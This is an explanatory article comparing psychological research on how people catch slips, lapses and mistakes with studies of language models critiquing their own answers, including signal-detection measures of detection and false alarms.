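# Can a language model detect its own errors, and which kinds escape it?

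## Kinds of error and what it takes to notice one

Error detection means noticing that a piece of work contains something wrong. Psychologists have studied how people do it since at least the 1960s. It now also matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers often have a model review its own answer before anyone relies on it. Researchers call the model's written verdict self-critique. Some proposals for supervising AI systems rely on self-critique, so it is important to know which errors it catches and which it misses. The study of human error provides terms for classifying them.

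Suppose a self-employed translator makes four errors in her tax return. She means to enter an income of 48,200 but types 42,800. She means to deduct her pension contributions but forgets after taking a phone call. She works out her car expenses with last year's mileage rate, although the rate has changed. She leaves out her first foreign grant because she has misunderstood the law and believes such grants are tax-free.

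These errors look similar on paper but have different causes. The mistyped income is a slip, an error of execution, because she intended to enter the right figure but typed the wrong one. The forgotten deduction is a lapse, an error of memory that leaves out an intended step or a stated requirement. The old mileage rate is a rule-based mistake, because she applied a familiar solution to a situation it no longer fits (applying a rule that was faulty from the start also counts). The error about the grant is a knowledge-based mistake, a wrong plan or belief that someone forms in a new situation because their knowledge is missing or false.

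In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the British psychologist James Reason gives medical examples of four kinds of error. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late makes a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose at all, because they don't know that kidney disease requires it, makes a knowledge-based mistake.

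### Where the four kinds come from

Donald Norman's *Errors in Human Performance* (1980) distinguishes mistakes, which occur up to and including the moment a person forms an intention, from slips, which occur afterwards, in carrying it out. His long list of slips includes capture errors, in which a well-practised sequence takes over from a similar one that the person intended. It also includes forgetting an intention and skipping a step, which later writers classed separately as lapses.

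The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* describes three levels at which operators of complex plants perform, whether well or badly. Skill-based performance is smooth and happens without conscious control. Rule-based performance follows a stored procedure that has worked before. Knowledge-based performance is reasoning from a mental model of how the system works, which people have to do when no procedure fits. People do not always move up a level when they should. Rasmussen cites testimony to Congress from an operator at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. The operator said the crew were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although nobody had written one for what was happening.

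Reason combined the two in his book *Human Error* (1990). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he sorted errors by Rasmussen's levels, placing slips and lapses at the skill-based level and dividing Norman's mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones.

These categories can overlap. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), lists omitted steps among typical slips and forgotten actions among lapses. The finished work also doesn't always show which kind of error occurred. If the translator had never heard that pension contributions were deductible, the same blank box would be a knowledge-based mistake. The classification depends on what the person intended, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a translator, who can simply be asked.

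The distinction is still useful because slips and mistakes differ in what it takes to notice them. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) explains why. When a person slips, the action conflicts with the intention, and that conflict can alert them to the error. When a person carries out a mistaken plan, there is no such conflict because the action is the one they intended. The translator who rereads her return may well notice the error at 42,800, but at the mileage line she will find just what she meant to write. She will probably notice that error only if something beyond her own plan, such as a letter from the tax office, alerts her to it. People catch far more of their slips than of their mistakes.

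Even so, slips can easily go unnoticed. HSE describes a chemist who swapped two figures when calculating how much of a base a reaction needed. Nobody was assigned to check the calculation, the reaction ran with 70% of the required amount, and the plant blew up.

### How a language model writes and rereads

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, write the probability of a whole text x of n tokens as a product:

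p(x) = p(x[1]) × p(x[2] | x[1]) × … × p(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1])

A language model predicts each token using only the tokens before it, so an early wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues from. In ordinary generation, the model cannot erase that token and can only correct it later.

Two common ways to pick the token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, ten runs on the same question may give several different answers. Many models also write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A later check can then examine the steps as well as the answer.

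A model checks an answer the same way it writes one, by generating text. The program gives it the question and the finished answer, and the model writes a verdict on whether the answer is correct. The one obvious advantage of this second pass is that the model can read the whole answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a very simple form of this procedure. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions. It then read each question with its own answer, replied yes or no to whether the answer was correct, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The first answers came from greedy decoding, which doesn't sample at random, so the gain cannot be due to a lucky second random draw.

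### Detecting, locating and correcting

Several abilities together produced that rise of 3.7 points. If the translator sees that the tax due is far too low, she has detected an error, but she may not know which line is wrong. If she traces it to the mileage line, she may still not know the new rate. Blavier and colleagues quote a definition of detection under which a person can realise that something has gone wrong without knowing what kind of error it is or what caused it. They also report Abigail Sellen and Norman's view that identifying an error and recovering from it are two further steps, either of which can fail after the previous one has succeeded. Research on language models similarly distinguishes detection, localisation (usually finding the first wrong step) and correction.

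Models, too, can manage one of these steps and fail at another. Samanta and colleagues had to give their correction procedure a separate exit for cases in which the check flags an answer as wrong but the model finds no faulty step in its reasoning. In an influential early experiment, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave five models of that time reasoning traces for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked for the first mistake. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake (or reported that there was none) in 53% of cases, on material where human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly. When the experimenters supplied the location, though, models could often correct the answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a solution even when they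 were given the reference solution.

Knowing where an error is does not guarantee that a model can fix it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its errors when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Hints pointing to the most suspect words raised the figure to 19.9%, close to the result with the true error locations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to flag steps where the arithmetic had probably gone wrong. The probe flagged 178 real errors, and the model fixed at most 11.8% of them (about 21) when prompted to recheck those steps.

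A model can correct more of its errors than it detects. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on school mathematics. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong and, in a separate test, corrected 45 of the 168. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 and corrected 43. Li's explanation is that a model asked to review its work may solve the problem afresh and get the right answer without judging the first one to be wrong. An improved second answer is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed the error.

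### With and without outside information

Whether a model notices an error depends on the information it has. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside information on whether it was right. An outside check adds something the model lacks, such as a calculator, a source, a failed software test, another model, or a person. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University and his colleagues surveyed this research and found that external tools typically helped. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kamoi describes detection as the bottleneck when a model works alone.

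It is easy to give a model outside help without noticing. Telling it "your answer is wrong" adds no facts about the subject, but the model no longer has to detect the error itself, so the 16.9% above is not a rate of intrinsic self-correction. Tyen and colleagues point to a less visible case in Reflexion and RCI, two early methods that used the known correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Stopping as soon as the answer is right keeps the model from changing it to a wrong one, which is not possible when the correct answer is unknown. Samanta and colleagues tested their method with and without an oracle, a checker that has access to the correct answer. The method gained 20 to 40% with the oracle and still produced a net gain without it, but they found that other self-correction systems could break more answers than they fixed when they had no oracle.

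### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

When a correct answer is changed to a wrong one, the change often begins with a false alarm, meaning that the checker flagged the correct answer as an error. The detection rate is the share of actual errors that the checker flags, so it doesn't count false alarms. A checker that calls every answer wrong would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. Li's figures don't account for false alarms because the detection test covered only wrong solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 82% may therefore reflect an ability to spot errors or merely a tendency to call any answer wrong.

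Kumaran and colleagues measured both sides. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. Scaled to 1,000 answers, of which 245 are wrong, the result looks like this beside three imaginary checkers:

| Checker | Errors flagged (of 245) | Correct answers flagged (of 755) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 245 | 755 | 100% | 100% | undefined |
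| Flags a third at random | 82 | 252 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B on its own answers | 78 | 15 | 32% | 2% | 1.6 |
| As sensitive as Gemma, but readier to flag | 172 | 109 | 70% | 14% | 1.6 |

Gemma and the random checker have almost the same detection rate. What separates them is the last column, d′ (read "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The theory supposes that every answer gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the checker raises a flag when the evidence passes a threshold. Wrong answers tend to give more evidence than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in units of their spread, is d′. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in terms of errors and flags is

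d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). For Gemma that is −0.47 − (−2.05), or about 1.6 from the rounded percentages; Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67. Two equal rates give 0. The formula has no value for the checker that flags everything, since z of 100% is infinite, but that checker separates nothing either.

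A second quantity, the criterion, measures where the threshold is. The last two rows of the table differ only in their criterion. Lowering the threshold more than doubles the number of errors caught and multiplies the false alarms by seven, but does not change the ability to tell right from wrong. A prompt that makes a model "more critical" may only lower its threshold. Readers also need to check what a paper counts as a hit, because swapping the labels for correct answers and errors reverses the sign of the criterion, though it leaves d′ unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues count an accepted correct answer as a hit and an accepted error as a false alarm.

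Extra checking can also produce more false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues had models judge a trace step by step instead of all at once, accuracy on flawless traces fell considerably. They suspect this is because each additional step is another chance to flag an error that isn't there. For instance, if each step has a 5% chance of being falsely flagged, and the chances are independent, a flawless trace of twelve steps has a 46% chance of at least one false flag.

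Gemma gave a yes or no, but many checkers give a score, such as a stated confidence. The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Gemma's stated confidence reached 0.74 on the trivia questions, and the probabilities it assigned to its own answer tokens reached 0.76. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to about 0.92.

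Neither measure depends on how common errors are, so they are good for comparing checkers but not enough for deciding whether to use one. In the test set of Tyen and colleagues, about 85% of the traces ended in a wrong answer. Calling every trace wrong would have scored 78 out of 100 on their F1 measure, a common summary of classification accuracy, and several of the models did worse. When errors are rare, most of a checker's flags can fall on correct answers. In the table, 78 of Gemma's 93 flags are justified. If a checker with the same two rates were given 1,000 answers of which only 20 were wrong, it would raise about 26 flags, about 20 of them on correct answers, and miss about 14 of the errors.

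## How often people catch their own errors

Measuring the share of errors people catch requires counting all of their errors, including those that nobody involved noticed. Researchers can do this in a laboratory task with a known answer, but not with a diary, because people write down only the errors they have noticed. Incident reports are also incomplete, since few people report an error that someone corrected in time. Psychologists have used all of these methods, and have also observed people at work and in simulated emergencies. Their results differ so much that the method seems to matter as much as the kind of error. The human detection rates below also come without false alarm rates, so they do not show how often people doubted correct work.

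### Experiments in which people think aloud

In an experiment the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood published in 1984, 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that they noticed 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of their execution errors, which Alexander equates with slips, but only 52% of their solution-method errors, in which they chose a wrong way to solve the problem.

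Those two groups made up 62% and 21% of the errors. Most of the others were skipped steps (9%) and errors in higher-level mathematics (5%). If these are shares of all errors made, the overall detection rate of 69% implies that people caught only about a quarter of the errors outside the two main groups. That would fit Allwood's finding that people have trouble noticing what they have left out.

Allwood also recorded how people came to notice their errors. Most often they suddenly saw, or thought they saw, what had gone wrong. They caught 64% of execution errors and 23% of solution-method errors this way. They caught another 22% and 26%, respectively, when a result seemed odd before they could say why. Routine checks, which people made without suspecting an error, caught only 2% and 5%. These checks are the closest human equivalent to a developer asking a language model to reread a finished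 answer, because nothing about the answer has raised suspicion yet.

Antonio Rizzo and colleagues (1987) used Allwood's categories in a larger experiment. Sixteen people searched a database while thinking aloud, under two conditions. In one, the difficulty of the task varied over four sessions. In the other, people looked for a different item in each session, but always in the same record. They made 1,277 errors in all and caught 1,097 of them, or 86%. Alexander gives the breakdown:

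| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied difficulty** | | | |
| Noticed suddenly | 72% | 42% | 15% |
| Noticed through an odd result | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Noticed in a routine check | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Missed | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| **Same record** | | | |
| Noticed suddenly | 82% | 82% | 29% |
| Noticed through an odd result | 4% | 10% | 37% |
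| Noticed in a routine check | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Missed | 5% | 6% | 32% |

People would be expected to miss a larger share of their mistakes than of their slips and lapses, but a clear gap appeared only for knowledge-based mistakes in the same-record condition. There, the share missed was about six times as large as for slips and lapses, while the share of rule-based mistakes missed was hardly any larger. In the varied-difficulty condition, people missed a slightly larger share of knowledge-based mistakes than of slips and lapses, and a slightly smaller share of rule-based mistakes.

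How people noticed their errors differed more consistently by type of error. Under both conditions, they mostly noticed slips and lapses suddenly, and more often noticed knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked wrong. To notice a knowledge-based mistake, a person usually has to wait for a result and needs some idea of what the right one would look like.

Rizzo and colleagues argued that people missed so many slips because someone working out an unfamiliar problem gives most of their attention to the plan and has little left for carrying it out. This makes slips more likely and harder to notice. Detection improved with practice, as people learned to use the system's feedback and formed more precise intentions.

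The great advantage of these experiments is that the researchers could count the errors people missed. But the experiments had few participants, and Alexander points out that people worked on simple tasks at their own pace, with few distractions. Having to talk through every step may also have made them more watchful than usual.

### Noticing an error and putting it right

James Reason discussed this research in *The detection of errors*, a chapter of his book *Human Error*. He argued that error detection was worth studying because errors will occur however well people understand their causes, so those who run hazardous systems need better ways to limit the consequences. He combined results from Allwood, from Rizzo's group and from a related 1987 study by Bagnara and colleagues, and found that people had caught an average of 86.1% of their skill-based errors (slips and lapses).

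SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, gives averages for all three levels, together with the ranges behind them:

| | Average detected | Range | Detected and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based errors | 86% | 75–95% | about 70% |
| Rule-based mistakes | 73% | 50–90% | about 50% |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 70% | 50–80% | about 25% |

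The average detection rates support the usual ordering only weakly. The averages for rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes differ by three points, while the rates behind each average vary by 30 or 40 points. The range for skill-based errors overlaps with both of the others. Alexander adds that the 86% average for skill-based errors combines slips with lapses, so it does not show whether people catch both equally well, and Allwood's results suggest that they do not.

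Aaron Brown also used these averages in a 2004 article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, to support features such as a delay on outgoing e-mail, which gives the sender a few minutes to recall a message. He wrote that people can detect 70 to 86% of errors immediately after making them. "Immediately" is too strong for Allwood's experiment, though. Some of the sudden realisations he recorded came well after the error, and others came after the person had puzzled over a strange result. With an e-mail delay, some senders would likewise notice their error only after the message had gone.

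People's detection rate is 16 percentage points higher for skill-based errors than for knowledge-based mistakes, but the gap grows to 45 points when the errors must also be corrected. Dividing the second rate by the first shows that people correct about 81% of the skill-based errors they notice, 68% of the rule-based mistakes and only 36% of the knowledge-based ones. The translator would know her real income as soon as she saw the mistyped figure, but she could not correct her error about the grant without learning the law.

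The figures for correction have no clear origin, which weakens an otherwise important contrast. SKYbrary cites no source for them and lists Reason's book only as further reading. They should carry less weight than the detection rates, because the first of those at least matches the 86.1% that Alexander traces to Reason and to three named studies.

Other research does support the idea that people can notice an error without being able to fix it. In *Using signal detection theory to investigate the role of visual information* (2020), Pinet and Nozari had people type without seeing the text they produced. The typists became only slightly less aware of their errors but corrected far fewer of them. So even when people know what they meant to type, they may notice a slip but fail to correct it if they can't see the text.

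People catch slips and lapses best, but these skill-based errors still form the largest group that goes undetected, because people make so many of them. According to SKYbrary, 61% of errors are skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based. Of 100 errors in those proportions, people would miss about nine skill-based errors, seven rule-based mistakes and three knowledge-based ones at the average detection rates. Knowledge-based work goes wrong more often per attempt, but people do much less of it.

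### Errors that people write in a diary

For *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to record every error they made during the day and what had alerted them to it. The nearly 600 entries ranged from clumsy movements to errors of judgement, and she used them to classify how people notice their errors.

In action-based detection, a person notices the error in the action itself. Practised typists, for instance, can tell that they have hit a wrong key without looking at the screen. In outcome-based detection, the result gives the error away. Limiting functions are obstacles that stop a person from going on, such as a lock that will not turn because they are using the wrong key. Finally, someone else may point the error out. Alexander gives the shares:

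| How the person found out | Share of all errors | Share without lapses |
|---|---|---|
| From the outcome | 39.5% | 53% |
| From another person | 15.6% | 21% |
| From the action itself | 11.2% | 15% |
| From a limiting function | 7.6% | 10% |
| Lapses, which Sellen set aside | 26.2% | – |

The right-hand column is a recalculation from Sellen's figures. She left lapses out of the comparison because she thought people notice them in a fundamentally different way. Someone who has forgotten to post a letter has no faulty action to observe. They remember it when they see a postbox, find that a goal is still unmet, or think back over the day.

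The diaries include only errors that somebody noticed, so we cannot conclude from the 15.6% that people catch about 84% of their everyday errors unaided, which would be close to the laboratory rate. The number of unnoticed errors could be small or very large. Mistakes are especially likely to be missing, because a person who still believes in a bad decision wouldn't think to write it down. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's observation that people may argue about whether something was a mistake even after it has come to light.

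The diaries also leave out errors that people catch too early to think of recording. Blavier and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to choose quickly between two responses while researchers recorded activity in their arm muscles. The muscle for the wrong response often twitched before the person gave the right one. These "error sketches" were ten times as common as actual errors, and people corrected all of them in time. At the level of muscle movements, people may well catch an even larger share of their slips than participants did in the statistics experiment.

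In the diary study, people noticed more than three times as many errors from the outcome as from the action itself. According to Sellen, catching an error this way requires a person to have some expectation about the result, be able to see it, pay enough attention to it, and connect a surprise with something they did. If any of these conditions fails, the person may miss the error even when the result is conspicuous. Experience can help, as when people check the year on a cheque in January because they know they tend to write the old one.

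### Errors at work that others observed

In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, an observer watched nine nurses give medicines and recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. The most common error was leaving out a dose (37%), followed by giving a drug no doctor had ordered for that patient (18%). Barker's team estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year in which staff filed 36 incident reports.

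The detection rates of zero and 86% are compatible because they measure different things. Barker's categories describe doses that a patient had already received or missed. If a nurse picked up the wrong bottle, saw the label and put it back, Barker would not have counted an error, but the statistics experiment would have counted one that the person caught. He measured only the errors that nurses had not already caught themselves, so he could not have found a high rate of self-detection.

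Barker's study also shows how a work routine can deprive people of the information they need to catch an error. The nurses updated patients' records from a medication card, not the doctor's original order, so comparing the record with the card would not reveal an error in the card. Staff also learned little from the patients' condition, because they attributed complications to the illness or to a reaction to the drug. Barker classified the errors only by their outward form, so his study does not show how many were slips, lapses or mistakes.

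Simulators make errors in thinking easier to see, because the experimenter chooses the fault and so knows when a diagnosis is wrong. In 1981 Van Eekhout and Rouse gave simulated engine-room failures to 36 ship's engineers, who made 86 errors. Of these, 27% were procedures carried out incompletely or in the wrong order, and 26% were misidentified faults. The engineers sometimes went ahead because what they saw partly matched what they expected, and did not look for evidence against their expectations.

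The engineer and psychologist David Woods studied the same problem in nuclear power stations. According to Blavier and colleagues, he showed in 1984 that operators easily caught their own errors of execution but needed an outsider with a "new mind" to identify a wrong diagnosis. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a later synthesis of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. When a crew had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from a crew member with a fresh point of view. Both accounts are qualitative, so they indicate that wrong diagnoses are harder for people to catch themselves than errors of execution, but not how much harder.

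The operators' first diagnosis was often reasonable. Woods and colleagues explain that in many emergencies the early evidence points to the wrong cause, and that people go wrong when they keep their first view as the evidence changes. They call this fixation and describe three forms. Some operators keep repeating the same action or rechecking the same instrument. Others try one idea after another but never consider the right one. Still others explain away every sign that anything is wrong.

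Operators who keep repeating the same action often notice that it isn't working, but they blame anything except their own diagnosis. Abandoning a diagnosis at every conflicting sign wouldn't be sensible either, because control rooms produce many false alarms. Operators who reacted to all of them could never form a coherent picture of the plant.

Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues in which another person detected the error in 30% of cases. Outsiders did better if they were experts, if they were present when the error occurred, and if it was a mistake rather than a slip. Mistakes are the kind of error that people find hardest to detect in their own work. It makes sense that outsiders are better at detecting them, because an outsider can't easily know that a person meant to press a different button but can judge whether a diagnosis fits the evidence.

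### What pilots reported

Alexander's own study, a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, used reports that pilots sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator and NASA set it up in 1975 to learn from incidents that did not end in an accident. Pilots have a strong reason to use it, because the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported within ten days.

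She reviewed 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights and kept 245. Many of the rest did not describe a specific error or did not explain how anyone had noticed it. Two researchers classified each error separately and then settled their disagreements. Where they could tell who had noticed the error, it was an air traffic controller in 53% of cases, the pilot who had made it in 24%, the other crew member in 19% and other ground staff in about 4%. Broken down by level of performance, the numbers were:

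| Who noticed | Skill-based errors | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 31 (19%) | 3 (10%) | 12 (50%) |
| The other crew member | 31 (19%) | 9 (31%) | 5 (21%) |
| Air traffic control | 96 (59%) | 17 (59%) | 6 (25%) |
| Other ground staff | 6 (4%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 164 | 29 | 24 |

Pilots are surely not as much worse than statistics students at catching slips as incident reports make them appear. Woods and colleagues cite Rasmussen's point that such reports count the errors people did not catch and correct in time. A captain who enters 3,000 feet instead of 8,000 has nothing to report if he corrects it a second later, but if he doesn't notice, the aircraft descends too far and a controller calls, he has an incident and a good reason to report it. Slips made up only 20% of the errors in Alexander's sample, against 41% for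 lapses and 39% for mistakes, as one would expect if pilots catch most slips before they have any effect.

Controllers also had information that pilots lacked. Many of the mistakes began with a misunderstood instruction. A pilot who has misheard an altitude flies to it as he intended, but the controller knows the correct altitude and can see the difference on a screen.

Routine checks look much more effective in the reports than in Allwood's experiment. Of the errors that someone on the flight deck caught, routine checks revealed 47% of the lapses and 32% of the mistakes. Airlines require pilots to compare their settings with specified values at fixed points in a flight, whereas Allwood's participants had to decide for themselves when and what to check. A prescribed check is particularly useful for catching a forgotten step because it does not depend on anyone remembering the step or seeing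 an odd result. However, Alexander thinks that pilots caught many of their lapses through routine checks only after the aircraft had broken a rule.

### Why pilots caught so few rule-based mistakes

In the last two columns of Alexander's table, pilots caught half of their knowledge-based mistakes but only a tenth of their rule-based ones. This contradicts the usual view that knowledge-based mistakes are the hardest to notice, and it surprised Alexander too.

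In one of her examples, a captain made a rule-based mistake by waiting for an automatic voice to call out 20 feet before he raised the nose for landing. That is normally a good rule, but the voice stays silent if the aircraft comes down too fast, and he landed very hard. Another captain made a knowledge-based mistake when he broke off an approach at low altitude without knowing that the automatic thrust control would disconnect, so the engines stayed at full power and the aircraft flew too fast.

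To explain the difference, Alexander uses Reason's phrase "strong but wrong". The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a guide for health workers, applies it to behaviour that follows past practice even though circumstances have changed. Alexander argues that a pilot who applies a well-tried rule feels sure of it and so does not look for evidence against it. A pilot who has to improvise is less certain, watches what happens and is therefore more likely to find out that the plan was wrong.

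The explanation is plausible, and it implies that people check least where they feel most sure, whether or not they are right. But confidence alone cannot explain why rule-based mistakes go unnoticed, because skill-based errors are also "strong but wrong" in Reason's comparison of the three levels, which the blog post *Human Error* (2005) reproduces. People usually catch a slip such as driving to the office on a Saturday out of habit quickly, because they meant to go somewhere else. If familiarity does hide rule-based mistakes, it must do so in combination with the fact that the person is carrying out the plan they intended.

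The laboratory results also count against her explanation. In both conditions of Rizzo's experiment, people missed about as many rule-based mistakes as slips and lapses, and no more rule-based mistakes than knowledge-based ones. Reason's averages for rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes are almost equal. Confidence may still do more harm where feedback is slow, since a cockpit may not show the result of a command at once, as a database does.

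Alexander's percentages are also less solid than they look. Pilots caught 3 of 29 rule-based mistakes and 12 of 24 knowledge-based ones. Even in samples this small, chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap (the 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 26% and 31 to 69%). The classification is a more serious problem. In Reason's scheme every mistake is either rule-based or knowledge-based, but Alexander's sample contains 94 mistakes and only 59 errors at those two levels. The researchers applied the two classifications independently and must have placed at least 35 mistakes at the skill-based level. Of the 90 mistakes for which the reports identify who noticed, pilots caught 17, or 19%, the same as their rate for skill-based errors.

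The way errors get into the database could produce the rest of the gap. Imagine that pilots make 100 rule-based and 100 knowledge-based mistakes and catch 70 of each, but at different times:

| | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot catches it early, no report | 67 | 40 |
| Pilot catches it late, report | 3 | 30 |
| Someone else catches it, report | 30 | 30 |
| Pilot's share of reported mistakes | 3 of 33 (9%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

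These invented numbers nearly match Alexander's percentages, even though the imaginary pilots are equally good at catching both kinds of error. The difference in timing is plausible. Rizzo's participants caught many of their rule-based mistakes suddenly, but usually needed an odd result to notice a knowledge-based one, which takes time to appear. In a cockpit, that delay may be long enough for the aircraft to leave its assigned path, giving the pilot something to report.

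Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether familiar rules stop pilots from looking for mistakes or whether pilots catch most rule-based mistakes before they need to report them. Alexander proposed that researchers follow up incident studies in simulators, where they could record every mistake, including those that pilots corrected straight away, and how long it took anyone to notice.

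## Why a checker can miss what it produced itself

People notice an error when an action or its result differs from what they intended or expected. Psychologists call this difference a mismatch. Blavier and colleagues distinguish internal feedback, in which a person compares the action with an intention held in memory, from external feedback, which comes from the surroundings. They cite Sellen's view that internal feedback reveals only slips, and that people therefore discover mistakes only through their surroundings or an obstacle.

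Sellen's view may be too strict. In one of Blavier and colleagues' examples of a mistake, someone making coffee boils the water before putting it in the machine. That person may remember that the machine has its own heater and so notice the mistake without outside help. A wrong intention gives no signal by itself, but other things the person knows can contradict it. Whether people catch their own mistakes therefore depends on how much information they can draw on that did not contribute to the mistake.

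### One signal or two

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) models mathematically how people judge their own decisions. Suppose a person watches a moving pattern and must say whether it is drifting left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person receives noisy evidence X, which varies around d in a bell curve with spread σ, and answers "right" if X is positive and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct.

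In a first-order model, the same evidence produces both the answer and the confidence in it. If both directions were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

Since |X| is never negative, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the other answer never looks more likely. Suppose the pattern drifts right but the evidence, with σ = 1, is −0.2. The person answers "left" with 60% confidence. They are unsure, but "left" still looks like the better answer, so they have no reason to conclude that they were wrong. First-order confidence is still useful for ranking answers by how doubtful they are, because it tends to be lower for wrong answers.

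That changes if more evidence arrives after the person has answered. A second, independent reading of +1.0 would raise the probability of "right" to 83% and lower confidence in "left" to 17%. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. In their more general second-order model, one signal drives the answer and a partly separate signal drives the evaluation. The person uses the evaluation signal to infer how likely the answer is to be correct, much as they would judge someone else's answer.

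In the second-order model, the answer also counts as evidence. Even when the evaluation signal is neutral, confidence can be around 70% because the person's answers are usually right. Two experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* support this part of the theory. People's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones better when they had information about their own action. The model also predicts that this information lowers confidence overall, but this happened in only one of the experiments.

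How many errors a person detects depends on how closely the evaluation signal follows the one behind the answer. Fleming and Daw's equations imply the following rates for a person who answers correctly 84% of the time and whose two signals are equally noisy:

| Correlation between the signals | Errors detected | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 2% |
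| 1 (first-order) | 0% | 0% |

The evaluation signal is equally accurate in every row. It reveals fewer errors at high correlations only because it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the signal that produced the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues apply the theory to language models. The first-order signal is the probability the model assigns to each token of its answer. With greedy decoding, these probabilities always favour the tokens the model chose. During a check, however, the model processes the finished answer together with the question. They compare answering to recall and checking to recognition. Someone may fail to recall a name yet recognise that the name they came up with is wrong.

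Their trivia experiment with Gemma suggests that the model's signal for checking answers is partly separate from the one that produces them. Among its wrong answers, token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated beforehand reached 0.74. Measurements of the model's activations also support this. Gemma nevertheless accepted most of its wrong answers. Either the two signals overlap heavily or the model requires strong evidence before it rejects an answer, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which. Some overlap is likely in any case, because a model uses the same learned parameters to answer and to check, so a falsehood learned in training can affect both.

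The lower limit of 0.5 applies only to answers the checker chose. Even a first-order checker can reject someone else's answer, because its own evidence may favour a different answer. A model may therefore find errors planted by researchers and still miss its own.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the following puzzle, A, B, C and D can each be true or false, and the task is to choose values that make every line true:

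- A or B or not C
- not A or C or D
- not B or not C or D
- not A or B or not D

Someone looking for a solution may have to try many of the 16 combinations, but someone checking the proposal "A and C are true, B and D are false" only has to read each line once to find that all four hold. If the proposal had made C false as well, the second line would have failed. With 40 letters there are more than a trillion combinations, but a check still takes one pass through the lines.

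A proposed solution can be checked against the puzzle itself. A wrong one breaks at least one line, whether it resulted from a misread symbol or a bad method, so the checker doesn't need to know what the author intended or anything else beyond the puzzle. This check doesn't work if the proposed answer is that no solution exists, because there are then no values to try.

Suppose someone asks a model when a minor composer was born, and it answers 1843 when the right year is 1834. Nothing in the question conflicts with 1843. To reject it, a checker has to know something about the composer, which is also what the model needed to answer correctly. A second look can help if the model learned the right year but failed to produce it, but it adds little if the model never learned the year.

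A check that catches an error may still not supply the right answer. When Gemma changed a wrong trivia answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time. With the logic puzzle, however, a checker can keep testing new proposals and detect when one works.

### Applying the four kinds of error to models

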